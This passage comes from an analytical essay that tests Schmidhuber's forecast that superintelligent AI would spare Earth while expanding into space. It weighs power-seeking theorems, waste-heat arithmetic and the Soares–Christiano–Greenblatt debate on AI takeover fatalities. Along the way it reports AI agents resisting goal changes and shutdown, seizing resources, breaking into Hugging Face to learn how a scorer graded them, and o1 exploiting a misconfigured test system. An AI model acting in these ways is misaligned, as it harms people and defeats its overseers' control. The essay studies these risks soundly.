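Schmidhuber's claims about the rest of the universe need a larger correction. In *AI and the (Really) Big Picture* he expected intelligence to permeate the visible cosmos by the time the universe is about 55 billion years old, and AI4I's lecture announcement, *IAS #04/2026 LECTIO MAGISTRALIS* (2026), still describes machine civilisations shaping "the entire cosmos". But the universe's expansion is accelerating, so most visible galaxies are already out of reach. The philosopher Toby Ord calculated in *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021) that a traveller leaving now at the speed of light could reach only about 5 percent of the galaxies we can see.

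Schmidhuber has wondered since he was a boy why we see no signs of other civilisations, and he told Fridman which explanations he had given up. He first thought that the huge voids between clusters of galaxies might each have an AI civilisation in the middle, using the energy of every star in a bubble a billion light-years wide. He dropped this idea when he learned that gravity alone explains the voids. Next he wondered whether dark matter, the invisible mass that keeps galaxies from flying apart, consisted of AI civilisations that use their stars' energy so efficiently that they appear dark. But he asked why our own galaxy, which must also contain a lot of dark matter, would then still have visible stars.

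Both ideas face a further objection. Machines that use starlight must give it off again as heat, so their stars would glow in the infrared. In 2015 Roger Griffith, Jason Wright and colleagues searched about 100,000 galaxies for this glow and found none that was turning more than 85 percent of its starlight into waste heat. The notes to Schmidhuber's 2025 interview in Metacast also list "encrypted civilizations". Good encryption would make their messages look like noise but would not hide their heat.

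Schmidhuber's present answer is that "maybe we are the first", at least within the few hundred million light-years that we can observe reliably. He argues that the universe is young and will one day be a thousand times older than it is now. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018), by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord, makes his answer more plausible. It accounts for the uncertainty about how often life and intelligence arise, and puts the chance that we are alone in the galaxy between 53 and 99.6 percent, depending on the method. If these estimates are right, an empty sky should not be surprising, and it is weak evidence of what machines do once they exist.

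In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Robin Hanson*, the economist Robin Hanson describes a model in which the universe starts empty and a few civilisations expand in spheres for billions of years until they meet. The title of the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's *Once we can see them, it’s too late* sums up the consequence. If a civilisation a billion light-years away expands at 90 percent of the speed of light, its ships arrive only about 110 million years after the first light from its expansion. At a quarter of the speed of light, the gap is three billion years. Seeing no such civilisations is therefore weak evidence against fast expansion and stronger evidence against slow expansion, which we would have had more time to notice.

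Other explanations fit Schmidhuber's claim less well. In Centauri Dreams' *Does Artificial Intelligence Explain the Fermi Question?* (2024), the astronomer Michael Garrett suggests that advanced AI cuts civilisations short before they can settle other planets. This works only if the AI is destroyed too, for example in a war it helps to start, because an AI that outlived its makers could still spread. Live Science's *Superintelligent AI in space could explain the Fermi Paradox* describes a proposal in which successful civilisations stay quiet and keep only a few backups among the stars. If machines usually do this, premise 4 is true only in a very modest form.

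Astronomers cannot yet tell whether nobody has built such machines or the machines exist but stay home. Schmidhuber's answer fits everything they have seen, but he reached it after two others had failed, and he chose it partly because it lets him keep his forecast. He told Fridman that if humans are the first, a nuclear war on Earth might affect the development of the whole universe, "so let's not mess it up".

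## Would it leave Earth's resources alone?

Premise 5 is that superintelligences and humans will have little to fight over. But the machines Schmidhuber describes want matter and energy, and Earth, where they start, has both. The larger supply in space gives them a reason to go there, but they could still use Earth's resources too.

### Means that serve almost any goal

In *The basic AI drives*, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2008) argued that an AI with a harmless goal may still do harm. He argued that sufficiently advanced systems of any design will have certain tendencies unless somebody explicitly counteracts them, including tendencies to improve themselves, protect themselves from damage, resist changes to their goals, and acquire resources.

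Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, illustrate the reasoning with an AI whose only goal is to have as many paperclips as possible. It will protect itself and resist changes to its goal, because it expects the world to contain fewer paperclips if it is destroyed or given a different goal. It will also gather resources, because it can make paperclips with them.

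In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom refined this into the thesis of instrumental convergence, which holds that agents with very different final goals, meaning the things they want for their own sake, will seek many of the same means. For example, a person who wants to cure malaria and a person who wants to win a yacht race both need money.

Compression progress is also a final goal, and most of Omohundro's list would help a machine pursue it. More sensors would collect more data, and more experiments would produce data that doesn't occur naturally. A faster computer would find patterns in data that look like noise to a slower one, such as the digits of pi. Schmidhuber's machine also keeps a complete record of its life, which takes more and more storage. All of this needs matter and energy. Survival helps too, since a machine can't learn while it is switched off. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking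 by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) notes that avoiding death in Atari games helps an agent explore out of curiosity as well as win, which fits the behaviour of Burda and colleagues' agents.

Curiosity has no natural end, because a machine can always record something new after it has learned all it can from its old records. By contrast, an AI that must make a thousand paperclips needs no more steel once it has made them and checked the count. The returns to curiosity may diminish, since a machine usually learns less from a second telescope than from the first, but they don't diminish for the machine that makes its own encrypted puzzles.

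Benson-Tilsen and Soares report that Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, speculated that an AI trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, might consume Earth to build computers that search for a proof.

Knowledge can also be a means to other goals. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the OpenAI agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 seemed mainly to be trying to learn how an automated scorer graded them. This proves very little about curious superintelligences, because the agents were trying to trick the scorer, which is quite unlike seeking knowledge for its own sake. A single incident also can't show what a far more capable machine would do with a planet.

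### A region the agent does not care about

Benson-Tilsen and Soares turned Omohundro's argument into a small mathematical model, the most direct formal test of premise 5. One of the claims they wanted to test was Frank Tipler's 2015 assertion, nearly the same as Schmidhuber's view, that resources are so abundant that powerful agents will leave humanity alone.

The model's universe consists of n separate regions. At each step the agent chooses an action in every region. Some actions use up resources, such as energy or materials, and others produce them, and the agent can spend what it gains in one region on any other. At the end it receives the score

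U(s) = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

where sᵢ is the final state of region i and Uᵢ(sᵢ) is the value that the agent places on that state. The agent always picks a plan with the highest possible score. It is indifferent to a region if Uᵢ is the same for every state the region could be in. Suppose that Earth and its people are in region h, and that the agent is indifferent to h.

A "cheap lunch" is a course of action in one region that returns everything it uses and yields something extra. Building solar panels is an example, because they eventually return more energy than their construction took. Let u be the best score the agent can achieve in the other regions without any resources from h. The main theorem says that every optimal plan takes resources from h if two things are true:

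- The agent can carry out a cheap lunch in h without diverting anything from its plans elsewhere.
- The proceeds would pay for a plan elsewhere that scores more than u.

A plan that takes nothing from h scores at most u in the other regions. The agent values all states of h equally, so what happens there cannot affect the total. The plan that uses resources taken from h scores more than u in the other regions, so it is better.

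In their toy example, each region is a row of cells containing 0, 1 or X. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which permanently turns the cell into X and yields one unit of energy. It can also use one unit of energy to turn a 0 into a 1. Its score is the number of ones in the regions it cares about.

Suppose the agent cares about a region that reads 0000 and is indifferent to one that reads 0110. If it leaves the second region alone, it has to burn two of the four cells it cares about to get the energy to change the other two, so it scores 2. If it burns the whole second region, leaving it as XXXX, it can change all four cells and score 4. Its score is the same whether or not the pattern 0110 mattered to someone who lived there.

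Now suppose the region the agent cares about starts as 1110. The agent needs only one unit of energy, so it can burn one cell of the neglected region and leave the other three. If the region it cares about starts as 1111, it has no use for the energy. The agent holds back in these cases because it can finish its goal. Benson-Tilsen and Soares show that it burns the neglected region completely, or all but one cell, whenever the other regions start with at least as many zeros as the neglected region has cells. Curiosity resembles a case where the zeros never run out, because a curious agent always has a use for more energy.

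A second version of the theorem lets the agent care about h a little. The agent still takes the resources if using them elsewhere would raise its score by more than the state of h could ever change it. Suppose a curious machine expects to learn a billion bits by watching an undisturbed Earth, and ten billion by turning Earth into telescopes and computers. It will build the telescopes and computers.

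This counts against Schmidhuber's idea of "protection through lack of interest". In the model, the only part of the agent's goal that can weigh against using Earth is the value it places on Earth. A machine that has lost interest in people places no value on Earth, which is the condition of the main theorem.

Humans wouldn't be much safer if a superintelligence were interested in them. If the toy agent cares about the region that reads 0110, it changes as many cells as it can to 1 and burns what it cannot use, so the original pattern still disappears. Similarly, the fascinated scientist would rather experiment on people than leave them as they are.

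### When the agent would stay out

The model's agent leaves region h alone if taking its resources would use up more than it yields. Benson-Tilsen and Soares think this is implausible for Earth. A square metre of land receives about ten million joules of sunlight a day, and the living matter on an average square metre holds about a hundred million joules.

Even the rock could return the energy used to launch it. Lifting a kilogram clear of Earth's gravity takes 62 million joules. If machines turned that kilogram into a square metre of solar collector with an efficiency of 20 percent, it would generate that much energy in less than three days of full sunlight at Earth's distance from the Sun. If the launch wasted nine-tenths of its energy, the collector would need about a month.

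Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that it may be easier to cool computers in space and to harvest sunlight in the asteroid belt. But they argue that anyone who expects the machines to leave people alone must also show that stripping Earth of its resources too would not be worth the effort.

Abundance does help people if the agent is short of something other than resources, such as robots. The theorem applies only when the agent can take Earth's resources without diverting anything from its other plans. If every robot it owns is more useful on Mercury, it will have none to spare for Earth. But Schmidhuber's robots build more robots, so the shortage would not last, and people would gain only a delay, though perhaps a long one.

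In the model, the agent also stays out if it has no use for what it would find, so Schmidhuber has a point here. Mercury contains enough material to surround the Sun at Earth's distance with collectors weighing a kilogram per square metre, so an AI that wanted only sunlight would not need Earth's rock. An AI that wanted rock to build computers would be more likely to have a use for it.

The main theorem is also limited, because it proves only that the agent takes something from region h. A few solar panels in the Sahara would satisfy that description. In the toy example the agent takes nearly everything, but only because every cell is equally easy to burn. On a real planet some resources are much harder to get than others, so a machine would stop when extracting more metal took more resources than the metal was worth. That limit would probably protect the mantle, but it is less likely to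 protect people, who live at the surface, where sunlight, fresh water and the accessible ores are.

The model also assumes that the agent knows everything it needs to know, stands outside the universe it acts on, and makes no mistakes. Regions in the model affect one another only through the agent's resources, but real heat and pollution spread between regions. Benson-Tilsen and Soares admit that their result may be a poor guide to which plans a limited program would find, but they expect a sufficiently powerful one to strip the same region of resources if it could work out how. Their agent feels no kindness, and it trades only while that gains it more than taking would.

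### What theorems about power leave open

Benson-Tilsen and Soares give their agent a particular kind of goal. In 2021, Alexander Turner, Logan Smith and colleagues asked more broadly what an agent is likely to do if we know nothing about its goal. They defined power, roughly, as the ability to achieve a wide variety of goals, and proved that in many situations seeking power is the best strategy for most goals.

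Suppose an agent reaches a fork in a road. If it turns left, somebody switches it off. If it turns right, it reaches a junction where it can choose any of three other endings. If the four endings are given different rewards at random, the highest reward will be on the right three times out of four, so for three-quarters of the possible goals, the agent does best by turning right and staying switched on. The theorems extend this counting argument to much more complicated worlds in which one choice leaves more endings open than another.

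They also make the strong assumptions that the agent chooses perfectly in a finite world whose rules it knows, and that every reshuffling of the rewards counts equally. Training does not make all these goals equally likely. An AI that has learned from human text and from rewards for helpful answers may have an unusual goal, which could be better or worse for people than the average.

It is also unclear what the theorems imply about Earth. Taking a planet apart gives an agent more material, but it rules out every outcome in which that planet has living things on it. An agent that mainly wanted to keep its options open might take apart lifeless planets first.

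In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), the philosopher Christian Tarsney imagines an agent with randomly generated final goals and asks which choices it would probably make. He finds some truth in the claim that such an agent would seek power. But he doubts that this claim will always help predict the agent's behaviour, because it is often impossible to tell which option gives an agent more power without knowing its goals. He adds that the claim is more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power, and a superintelligence could be one of them.

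Dmitri Gallow is more sceptical. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), he concludes that random desires only bias an agent toward certain choices and do not guarantee them. He finds a bias toward choices that leave more options open later, but no separate bias toward gathering resources.

In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, David Thorstad criticises the model of Benson-Tilsen and Soares, among other results. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) identifies a gap in most of these results. Even if a wide range of agents would pursue power, we still don't know how much they would pursue. Most people sometimes pursue money, but few ruin a country to get it. A forecast of catastrophe needs the much stronger claim that many agents would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently.

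These criticisms are persuasive against predictions about AI in general, but less so against predictions about a purely curious machine, because its goal is known. Under Schmidhuber's formula, the machine maximises its total reward, and that reward contains nothing else that might make it stop. A person gives up chasing money when it means losing too much sleep or too many friends, but the machine has no competing concerns like these.

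The critics could reply that nobody is likely to build a machine that maximises so single-mindedly. They may be right, since developers already cap curiosity rewards. But a machine with modest goals would also have little reason to build trillions of factories in space. Schmidhuber's claim requires machines that want enough resources to expand across the galaxy but don't want Earth's.

### The argument of Yudkowsky and Soares

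In 2025 Soares, who co-wrote the paper on the neglected region with Benson-Tilsen, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky. The book applies the same reasoning to machines with any goal, not just curiosity.

Engineers make an AI by adjusting billions of numbers until it behaves well in training. They don't write its goals into it, and they don't know what it will want when it becomes more capable. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution. It favoured human ancestors who sought out energy-rich food, but their descendants invented sweeteners with no calories. In the same way, a superintelligence's goals would probably resemble what its makers intended only under the conditions of its training.

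Whatever a curious superintelligence wants, it could probably get more of it with more matter and energy, and it could find a better use for that matter than keeping people alive. It might kill people without hating them, by building over farmland or heating the planet with its industry. The encryption device that Yudkowsky described to Schmidhuber in 2009 is a small example of the same worry.

Yudkowsky and Soares can accept most of what Schmidhuber says about space, since they also expect a superintelligence to go there. They disagree with him about whether it would leave Earth intact on its way out. Schmidhuber has offered little support for his view beyond the abundance of resources elsewhere, which the model shows is not enough.

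The best replies to the book concern earlier steps in its argument. In a review in the magazine Asterisk, Clara Collier argued that the book's story depends on AI becoming overwhelmingly powerful very quickly, and that the book does too little to defend this premise. If progress is more gradual, people can discover strange goals in weaker systems and learn to correct them. The philosopher William MacAskill objected to the book's comparison of AI training with evolution, because developers can examine an AI in many situations and change its training when they dislike the result, which evolution could not do. He also distinguished an AI whose goals are slightly off from one that would kill everybody.

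These objections are serious and make the book's near-certainty hard to justify. But they don't help Schmidhuber, because they depend on people being able to shape what AIs want, which he denies in premise 1. If he is right about that, he needs a different reason to expect superintelligences to spare Earth.

### Before the machines can leave

Even machines that intended to leave Earth would first have to go through the start-up phase, which may be the most dangerous part of Schmidhuber's forecast.

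In principle the phase could be short, if a few dozen tonnes of equipment were enough to start an industry on the Moon, as its planners hope. But 40 tonnes of equipment would have to double 30 times to match the roughly 40 billion tonnes of metal already in use on Earth. Starting with a million tonnes would cut that to about 15 doublings. An AI in a hurry would therefore have good reason to expand industry on Earth for a while, if only to launch more equipment at the start.

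Estimates of how fast robots could expand industry vary widely. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, start from current factories. They estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and that output was doubling every six months, though from a very small base. Production of robotic arms, a mature industry, took about eight years to double. If demand for capable robots surged at the end of 2027, they think manufacturers could plausibly be making 5 to 10 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, with precision gears as the tightest bottleneck. Their estimate assumes that humans run the factories and leaves out the effect of robots building robots.

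Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates that effect using 2017 US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others. In a normal economy, building more factories soon becomes pointless because there is nobody to work in them. Once machines can also make the workers, the economy can put most of its output into growth. Binder finds that it would then double about once a year, or closer to once every two years without fossil fuels. Growth would start more slowly, with electricity generation taking about four years to double and another two to double again.

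Binder assumes no new technology, which makes his estimate cautious in one respect. But he also assumes that AI can run every kind of machine, and his maximum rate leaves almost nothing for people to consume. He calculates that the economy would still double every 20 months if it reinvested only half its output.

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a self-described rough research note, also estimates an initial doubling time of about a year, though its appendix settles on "a few years". One of its methods compares American manufacturers' annual output with the value of their buildings and equipment. The ratio is about one to two, which suggests a doubling time of two years. The note also suggests that doublings could eventually take days or weeks, because fruit flies and rats multiply that fast, but this is much more speculative. A commenter on the LessWrong copy thinks the note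 underestimates the shortest time in which a solar-powered factory could copy itself. Today's solar panels take roughly a year to generate the energy used to make them, so the objection is reasonable unless machines find a way to make panels with much less energy.

Industry turns nearly all the energy it uses into heat sooner or later. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, calculate what this does to a planet. The surface has to radiate away as much energy as it receives, and its radiation rises with the fourth power of its temperature. With extra heat Q per square metre, the warming is

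ΔT = T₀ × [(1 + Q/F)^(1/4) − 1]

where T₀ is the present average surface temperature, 288 kelvin (15°C), and F is the sunlight Earth absorbs, about 238 watts per square metre averaged over the whole surface. Humanity's energy use currently adds about 0.04 watts.

If industry used 1 percent of F, about 60 times present energy use, the surface would warm by about 0.7°C. At 10 percent, about 600 times present use, it would warm by about 6.9°C. The table shows what happens as energy use doubles repeatedly.

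| Doublings of energy use | Energy use (today = 1) | Share of absorbed sunlight | Warming before feedbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.02% | 0.01°C |
| 6 | 64 | 1.1% | 0.8°C |
| 9 | 512 | 8.6% | 6°C |
| 10 | 1,024 | 17% | 12°C |
| 12 | 4,096 | 69% | 40°C |

The first six doublings do little damage by this measure, but the next few do an enormous amount. Balbi and Lingam cite research suggesting that rapid warming of about 6°C could collapse biodiversity worldwide. Warming of 12°C would make large areas too hot for humans and most other mammals to survive. At around 42°C of warming, the planet could begin to lose its water to space.

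The true warming would probably be higher, because the formula leaves out feedbacks such as extra water vapour in the air. When Balbi and Lingam compared the formula with climate simulations for industrial regions, it gave 0.36°C and the simulations gave 0.44 to 0.54°C. Greenhouse gases from human activity now trap about 2.7 watts per square metre, slightly more than the extra heat in the 1 percent case, and Earth has already warmed by more than a degree.

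Energy use has grown by an average of about 2 percent a year since 1800, and at that rate nine doublings would take about three centuries. If it instead followed Binder's path for electricity and then doubled every one or two years, nine doublings would take 13 to 20 years. This faster estimate is only illustrative, since no one has run such an economy and governments might stop it. But it is shorter than the few decades that planners expect a lunar industry to need before it can support itself.

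The added heat depends on the energy source. The figures in the table apply to nuclear power, fossil fuels or energy beamed down from space, all of which add heat that Earth would not otherwise have received. Solar panels on the ground mostly use sunlight that would have warmed the surface anyway. Balbi and Lingam calculate that, for perfectly black panels, the extra heat could be as little as 30 percent of the energy collected.

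But solar panels need land. At 20 percent efficiency, an industry using 60 times today's energy would need about 30 million square kilometres of panels, roughly the area of Africa. Forethought imagines running 100 trillion humanoid robots on 5 percent of the sunlight that reaches Earth. Panels of the same efficiency would need more space than all the land on the planet to power them. If the robots ran on nuclear power instead, the formula gives nearly 6°C of warming.

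Heat could push machines into space, as Schmidhuber expects, because in orbit they could use far more energy without warming a planet. However, the heat would harm people first. Air at 45°C makes computers harder to cool but does not stop them, whereas the same air, if it is humid, kills people within hours. A machine indifferent to people would have a reason to move its industry off Earth when cooling became too difficult, and by then farms could already have failed.

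Earth's resources are also most useful to machines at this stage. By Benson-Tilsen and Soares's figure, all living matter on land contains about as much energy as humanity now uses in 23 years. A young machine economy might find that worth burning, but the Sun gives off the same amount in about 40 microseconds, so machines with a Dyson swarm would gain almost nothing from it.

The machines would also have a strong reason not to slow down. Earth receives so little of the Sun's light that finishing a full Dyson swarm one year earlier would give an AI as much energy as Earth receives in 2.2 billion years. An AI might be willing to give up Earth's sunlight forever once it had the rest of the Sun's, but unwilling to wait a few extra years at the start.

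## What would sparing Earth cost, and would an indifferent AI pay?

Schmidhuber's optimism is most convincing on how little an AI would give up by sparing Earth. Earth receives so little of the Sun's light and makes up so little of the solar system's mass that an AI could leave it alone and lose almost nothing. People often spend a larger share of their income on things they barely care about. On this view, the AI doesn't have to be kind, only willing to give up a tiny share of the available resources.

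In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), Yudkowsky replied to people who argue this way, especially effective accelerationists, who want AI development to go as fast as possible. He compared the AI to Bernard Arnault, the head of the luxury group LVMH, who then had about $170 billion. The fraction of the Sun's light that reaches Earth, applied to Arnault's fortune, comes to $77.18. Arnault could easily send $77 to any stranger who asked, but he doesn't. Yudkowsky argued that whether Arnault would spend $77 on something, even a cookie, depends almost entirely on whether he wants to and very little on his having $170 billion. He was not claiming that Arnault never does any good.

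He added that an AI that wanted people to live would hardly need a large solar system. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 billion watts, roughly 1/200,000 of the sunlight that falls on Earth.

The theorem of Benson-Tilsen and Soares also implies that an indifferent agent won't give up even a small amount of resources to spare Earth. The abundance of resources in the solar system still matters because it makes the sacrifice smaller. If the sacrifice is small enough, a very weak motive to spare Earth is sufficient, but abundance can't create that motive.

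The AI might also want so little that it never builds a swarm. Yudkowsky says companies would treat an AI that retired to the woods with one solar panel as a failure and build another. He also points to a 2024 incident in which OpenAI gave its o1 model a computer-security exercise whose target had failed to start. The model found a misconfigured part of the test system, used it to start a new copy of the target, and read off the answer. The incident shows that o1 persisted at an assigned task, which is much less than wanting unlimited energy. But Schmidhuber's forecast is not about an AI that wants too little to build a swarm.

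### The price in sunlight and rock

A complete Dyson swarm inside Earth's orbit would block the Sun. Whether Earth would then freeze over, as Soares (2023) writes in *But why would the AI kill us?*, depends on what the swarm does with the energy. If its machines use the energy where they are, they must radiate it away as infrared, and enough would reach Earth to keep it at about 5°C. But the planet would still be dark, so plants would die, and so would nearly everything that eats them.

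Yudkowsky imagines the AI leaving a hole in the swarm for Earth. Earth would receive its usual sunlight through the hole, plus a similar amount of energy as infrared from the rest of the swarm, and its average temperature would rise from 15°C to at least 45°C. To keep Earth habitable, the machines would also have to aim their radiators away from it or shade it from the heat. This would take few of their resources, but they would have to do it on purpose rather than simply ignore Earth.

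Earth holds a much larger share of the nearby rock, so an AI that never left the solar system and wanted to build as many computers as possible out of rock would give up a lot of material by sparing it. An AI that expected to reach other stars would find plenty of rocky planets there.

The Sun may be more useful to an AI as material than as a source of light. *On Eating the Sun* (2025) points out that the Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light-years, and that the theoretical limit on how much a computer can calculate rises with its mass-energy. An AI that took the Sun apart could still light Earth artificially for the five billion years that the Sun would otherwise have lasted, using only about two parts in a hundred billion of the Sun's mass as fusion fuel.

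### The price in time

Delay is different, because the universe is expanding. The galaxies that a traveller leaving today at the speed of light could ever reach lie within about 16.5 billion light-years, which matches Ord's figure of 5 percent of the visible ones. Each year of waiting takes one light-year off that radius r. Volume grows with the cube of the radius, so the share of galaxies lost in a year is

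3 × (1 light-year) / r = 3 / 16,500,000,000 ≈ 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰

or about 180 parts per trillion. Travelling at a constant fraction of the speed of light gives the same share, since the radius and the yearly loss shrink together.

An older estimate is slightly higher. Bostrom (2003) argued in *Astronomical Waste* that because galaxies last for billions of years, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. By that estimate, each year of delay loses just under one part in a billion of the future's value. Bostrom was advising humans to put safety before speed, but the same arithmetic applies to a patient AI.

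The table uses the lower estimate and assumes 20 billion reachable galaxies.

| Delay | Share of galaxies lost (parts per trillion) | Galaxies lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| 1 month | 15 | 0.3 |
| 1 year | 180 | 4 |
| 10 years | 1,800 | 36 |
| 30 years | 5,500 | 110 |

The length of the delay would depend on how fast machines can build. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) argue that humanity itself could probably start colonising distant galaxies in the foreseeable future. They propose taking Mercury apart and turning it into solar collectors, which would power further mining. They estimate that this would take about 30 years if turning rock into working collectors takes about five. Armstrong had outlined the project in a 2012 lecture, and Space.com's *How to Build a Dyson Swarm* reports that he assumed robots could use about half of the planet.

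In *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*, the blogger thequantummilkman calls this kind of engineering fun but easy to criticise. Heat is one difficulty. Lifting all of Mercury against its own gravity takes about 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules. If a tenth of that energy heated the ground and the machines had to keep the surface below 700°C, the job would take over a thousand years. They could avoid most of this by making thinner collectors or placing them closer to the Sun, where fewer would be enough.

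Sparing Earth delays the AI only by the extra time it takes to grow in space instead of on Earth, not by the whole 30 years, because building a swarm takes time in any case. Suppose the AI needs ten doublings of industry that would ruin Earth if they happened there. If industry doubles every year on Earth and every two years on Mercury, moving those doublings to Mercury adds ten years. If doubling takes one month on Earth and two on Mercury, it adds ten months. If industry grows as fast on Mercury as on Earth, the only delay is the time needed to get there.

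For an AI that will only ever have the Sun, giving up Earth's sunlight for the next five billion years is equivalent to a delay of about 2.3 years, the time the Sun takes to emit that much energy. An AI that expects to reach 20 billion galaxies of 100 billion stars each loses about 11,000 stars for every second of delay. For that AI, giving up the same sunlight is equivalent to a delay of 0.04 trillionths of a second. Giving up the entire Sun is equivalent to a delay of no more than a tenth of a millisecond, so such an AI would care almost entirely about time.

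Both answers assume that a joule in a billion years is worth as much as a joule today. If the AI with only the Sun discounts the future by 1 percent a year, its 2.3-year loss shrinks to about 1.4 seconds. Schmidhuber's formula has no discounting, so his machine would be patient and would lose at most a few parts per billion by delaying.

Competition can make an AI lose much more by sparing Earth. If two AIs are the same size and their industries double every month, one that pauses for a month to protect people ends up half as large as its rival. If they then divide the universe in proportion to their size, the one that paused gets a third instead of a half, so it loses a sixth of the universe rather than 15 parts per trillion. An agreement between the two could prevent this, but the trillions of AIs that Schmidhuber expects would find such an agreement about as hard to keep as a ban on growth.

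### A little kindness

Soares's post is about an AI that is completely indifferent to people. Paul Christiano, who researches how to make AIs want what their makers intend (AI alignment), replied that Soares should put numbers on the argument. Christiano guessed that killing humans would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources, and that keeping Earth livable would delay it by closer to a month than a year. With so little at stake for the AI, he argued, even a tiny preference about people would decide what happens to them.

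Christiano observed that humanity spends a trillionth of its income, about $100 a year, on all sorts of things. It spends far more than that on protecting the environment, and would do so to treat fictional characters well or to respect gods that most people don't believe in. He expects AIs to have messy preferences too. He thinks the chance that an AI cares slightly about the civilisation that made it could be as low as 50 percent, but not as low as 10 percent.

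Soares conceded that an AI was moderately likely to care a tiny bit about something similar to humans, but he did not expect this to save them, because the AI might prefer an improved version. Future people who preserved nature might also end the suffering of wild animals, leaving nature different from what it is now. Similarly, an AI with a slight fondness for humans might replace them with creatures it liked better. Soares also believes that making an AI care about people even a little is almost as hard as solving alignment as a whole.

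One commenter asked why existing language models, which seem to care about people, don't count against this. Soares replied that a model's ability to predict what a caring person would say is poor evidence that it cares. The commenter still had a point, because a system that understands human values this well is probably easier to train to share them. Neither argument gives a reason to expect Schmidhuber's machine to care about people, since its only reward is compression progress.

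Christiano thought an AI might care nothing for people and kill them incidentally for resources, but he considered that less likely than several other ways for them to die. He and Soares therefore disagree mainly about whether an AI would be indifferent, and hardly at all about what it would do if it were.

An AI that cares slightly about humans may still not spare Earth. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argued in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025) that an extremely small motivation to spare people could be enough to stop industry from killing most of them. A commenter on his post called it a fallacy to assume that an AI that cares slightly would spend a small share of its resources accordingly. A shopper who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1 percent of the budget on apples.

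To judge the objection, suppose an AI values every star equally and humanity's survival as much as K stars. It will accept any delay that loses it fewer than K stars. Another reader, replying on Redwood Research's site, imagined an AI that counts each human death as −1 and each star it can use as +1,000, and thought it would slow its expansion to spare people. To this AI, eight billion deaths are as bad as losing eight million stars. If delay loses it 11,000 stars a second, it would wait about 12 minutes.

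Greenblatt has a different kind of caring in mind, where the AI is willing to spend a certain fraction of its wealth however rich it becomes. For example, its satisfaction might be

U = log(G) + w

where G is the number of galaxies it gets and it receives w only if humanity survives. A month's delay lowers log(G) by 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹, so the AI will wait a month if w is greater than that. With this kind of caring, a tiny w really is enough.

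The main disagreement is over which kind of preference an AI would have. Greenblatt argues that even people with fairly utilitarian views wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. His critics reply that people are bad at feeling the difference between large numbers, and that a highly capable mind is unlikely to share this weakness. Respect for those already living somewhere is a more plausible explanation for human restraint than insensitivity to large numbers, and an AI could in principle have that respect. But Schmidhuber's formula adds up bits, so his machine has the first kind of preference, with K equal to zero.

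### Trade, and powers that might be watching

People might instead buy their sunlight. Economists have known since David Ricardo in the nineteenth century that two countries can gain from trade even if one of them is better at making everything. In Yudkowsky's example, Freedonia needs 6 hours to make 10 hotdogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns, while Sylvania needs 10 hours for either batch. If each makes 30 hotdogs and 30 buns for itself, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania 50. If Freedonia instead makes 30 extra buns and trades them to Sylvania for 15 hotdogs, it works 25 hours and Sylvania 45.

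This is correct, but it assumes that Sylvania continues to exist. Freedonia might gain still more by taking Sylvania's land. The law does not rule that out, and Yudkowsky points out that it did not protect Native Americans. To survive by trade, humans would have to use Earth's sunlight to produce more of what the AI values than the AI could produce with the same sunlight. He compares this to selling Arnault a cookie for $77 when Arnault can buy the same cookie elsewhere for less.

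Horses are a discouraging precedent. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million by 1960, after cars and tractors had taken over their work. Soares notes that many of the remaining horses are alive because people like them. He expects an AI to stop trading with people once it can rearrange their atoms into a better trading partner. Humans have more to offer early on, while AIs still need human factories. They could ask for protection in return, but they would need a way to make the AIs keep that promise afterwards.

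Others might reward an AI for sparing humanity. An AI that spreads through space could meet aliens who would give it something in exchange for living humans. It might also suspect that it is in a simulation, built by some other power to see how it treats weaker beings. Some philosophers also argue for acausal trade, in which agents who never meet cooperate because each can work out what the other would do. Under his post, Greenblatt estimated a 35 percent chance that an AI would care enough for its own reasons to use more than a ten-billionth of its resources on people. He estimated a 75 percent chance that trade of this kind would make it worth using that much, provided that the AI takes such trade seriously and nobody offers it more for a different outcome.

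Both provisos are open to doubt. Soares said that one version of the theory had seemed like "mumbo-jumbo" whenever he looked at it closely, though he did not rule out a future for humans in an alien zoo. A commenter under Greenblatt's post argued that collectors who are only curious about humans might prefer a stored copy to a living population that has changed over millions of years. The AI could scan people's brains, kill them, and keep the files. Greenblatt estimates that running people as programs might take about a trillionth of the AI's resources, while preserving Earth might take up to a billionth. Storing the files without running them would take even less, but he counts people stored that way as dead.

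Caution can also work against humans. For a patient AI, a one-in-a-billion chance of losing everything is as bad as a delay of more than five years. If it thinks a powerful observer is that likely to punish it for killing people, it should spare them. But Soares points out that people who have built one superintelligence could build another, and he thinks taking them apart would be easier than watching them forever. By the same reasoning, the AI should remove even a one-in-a-billion threat from humans.

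Christiano thinks guarding people would take much less than a trillionth of an advanced civilisation's resources. Another commenter suggested assigning several superintelligent police to each human, which would add little to the resources needed to keep that human alive. These points answer Soares's argument if the AI is already well established, but guarding people would be much harder in the early years, when they still have armies and data centres.

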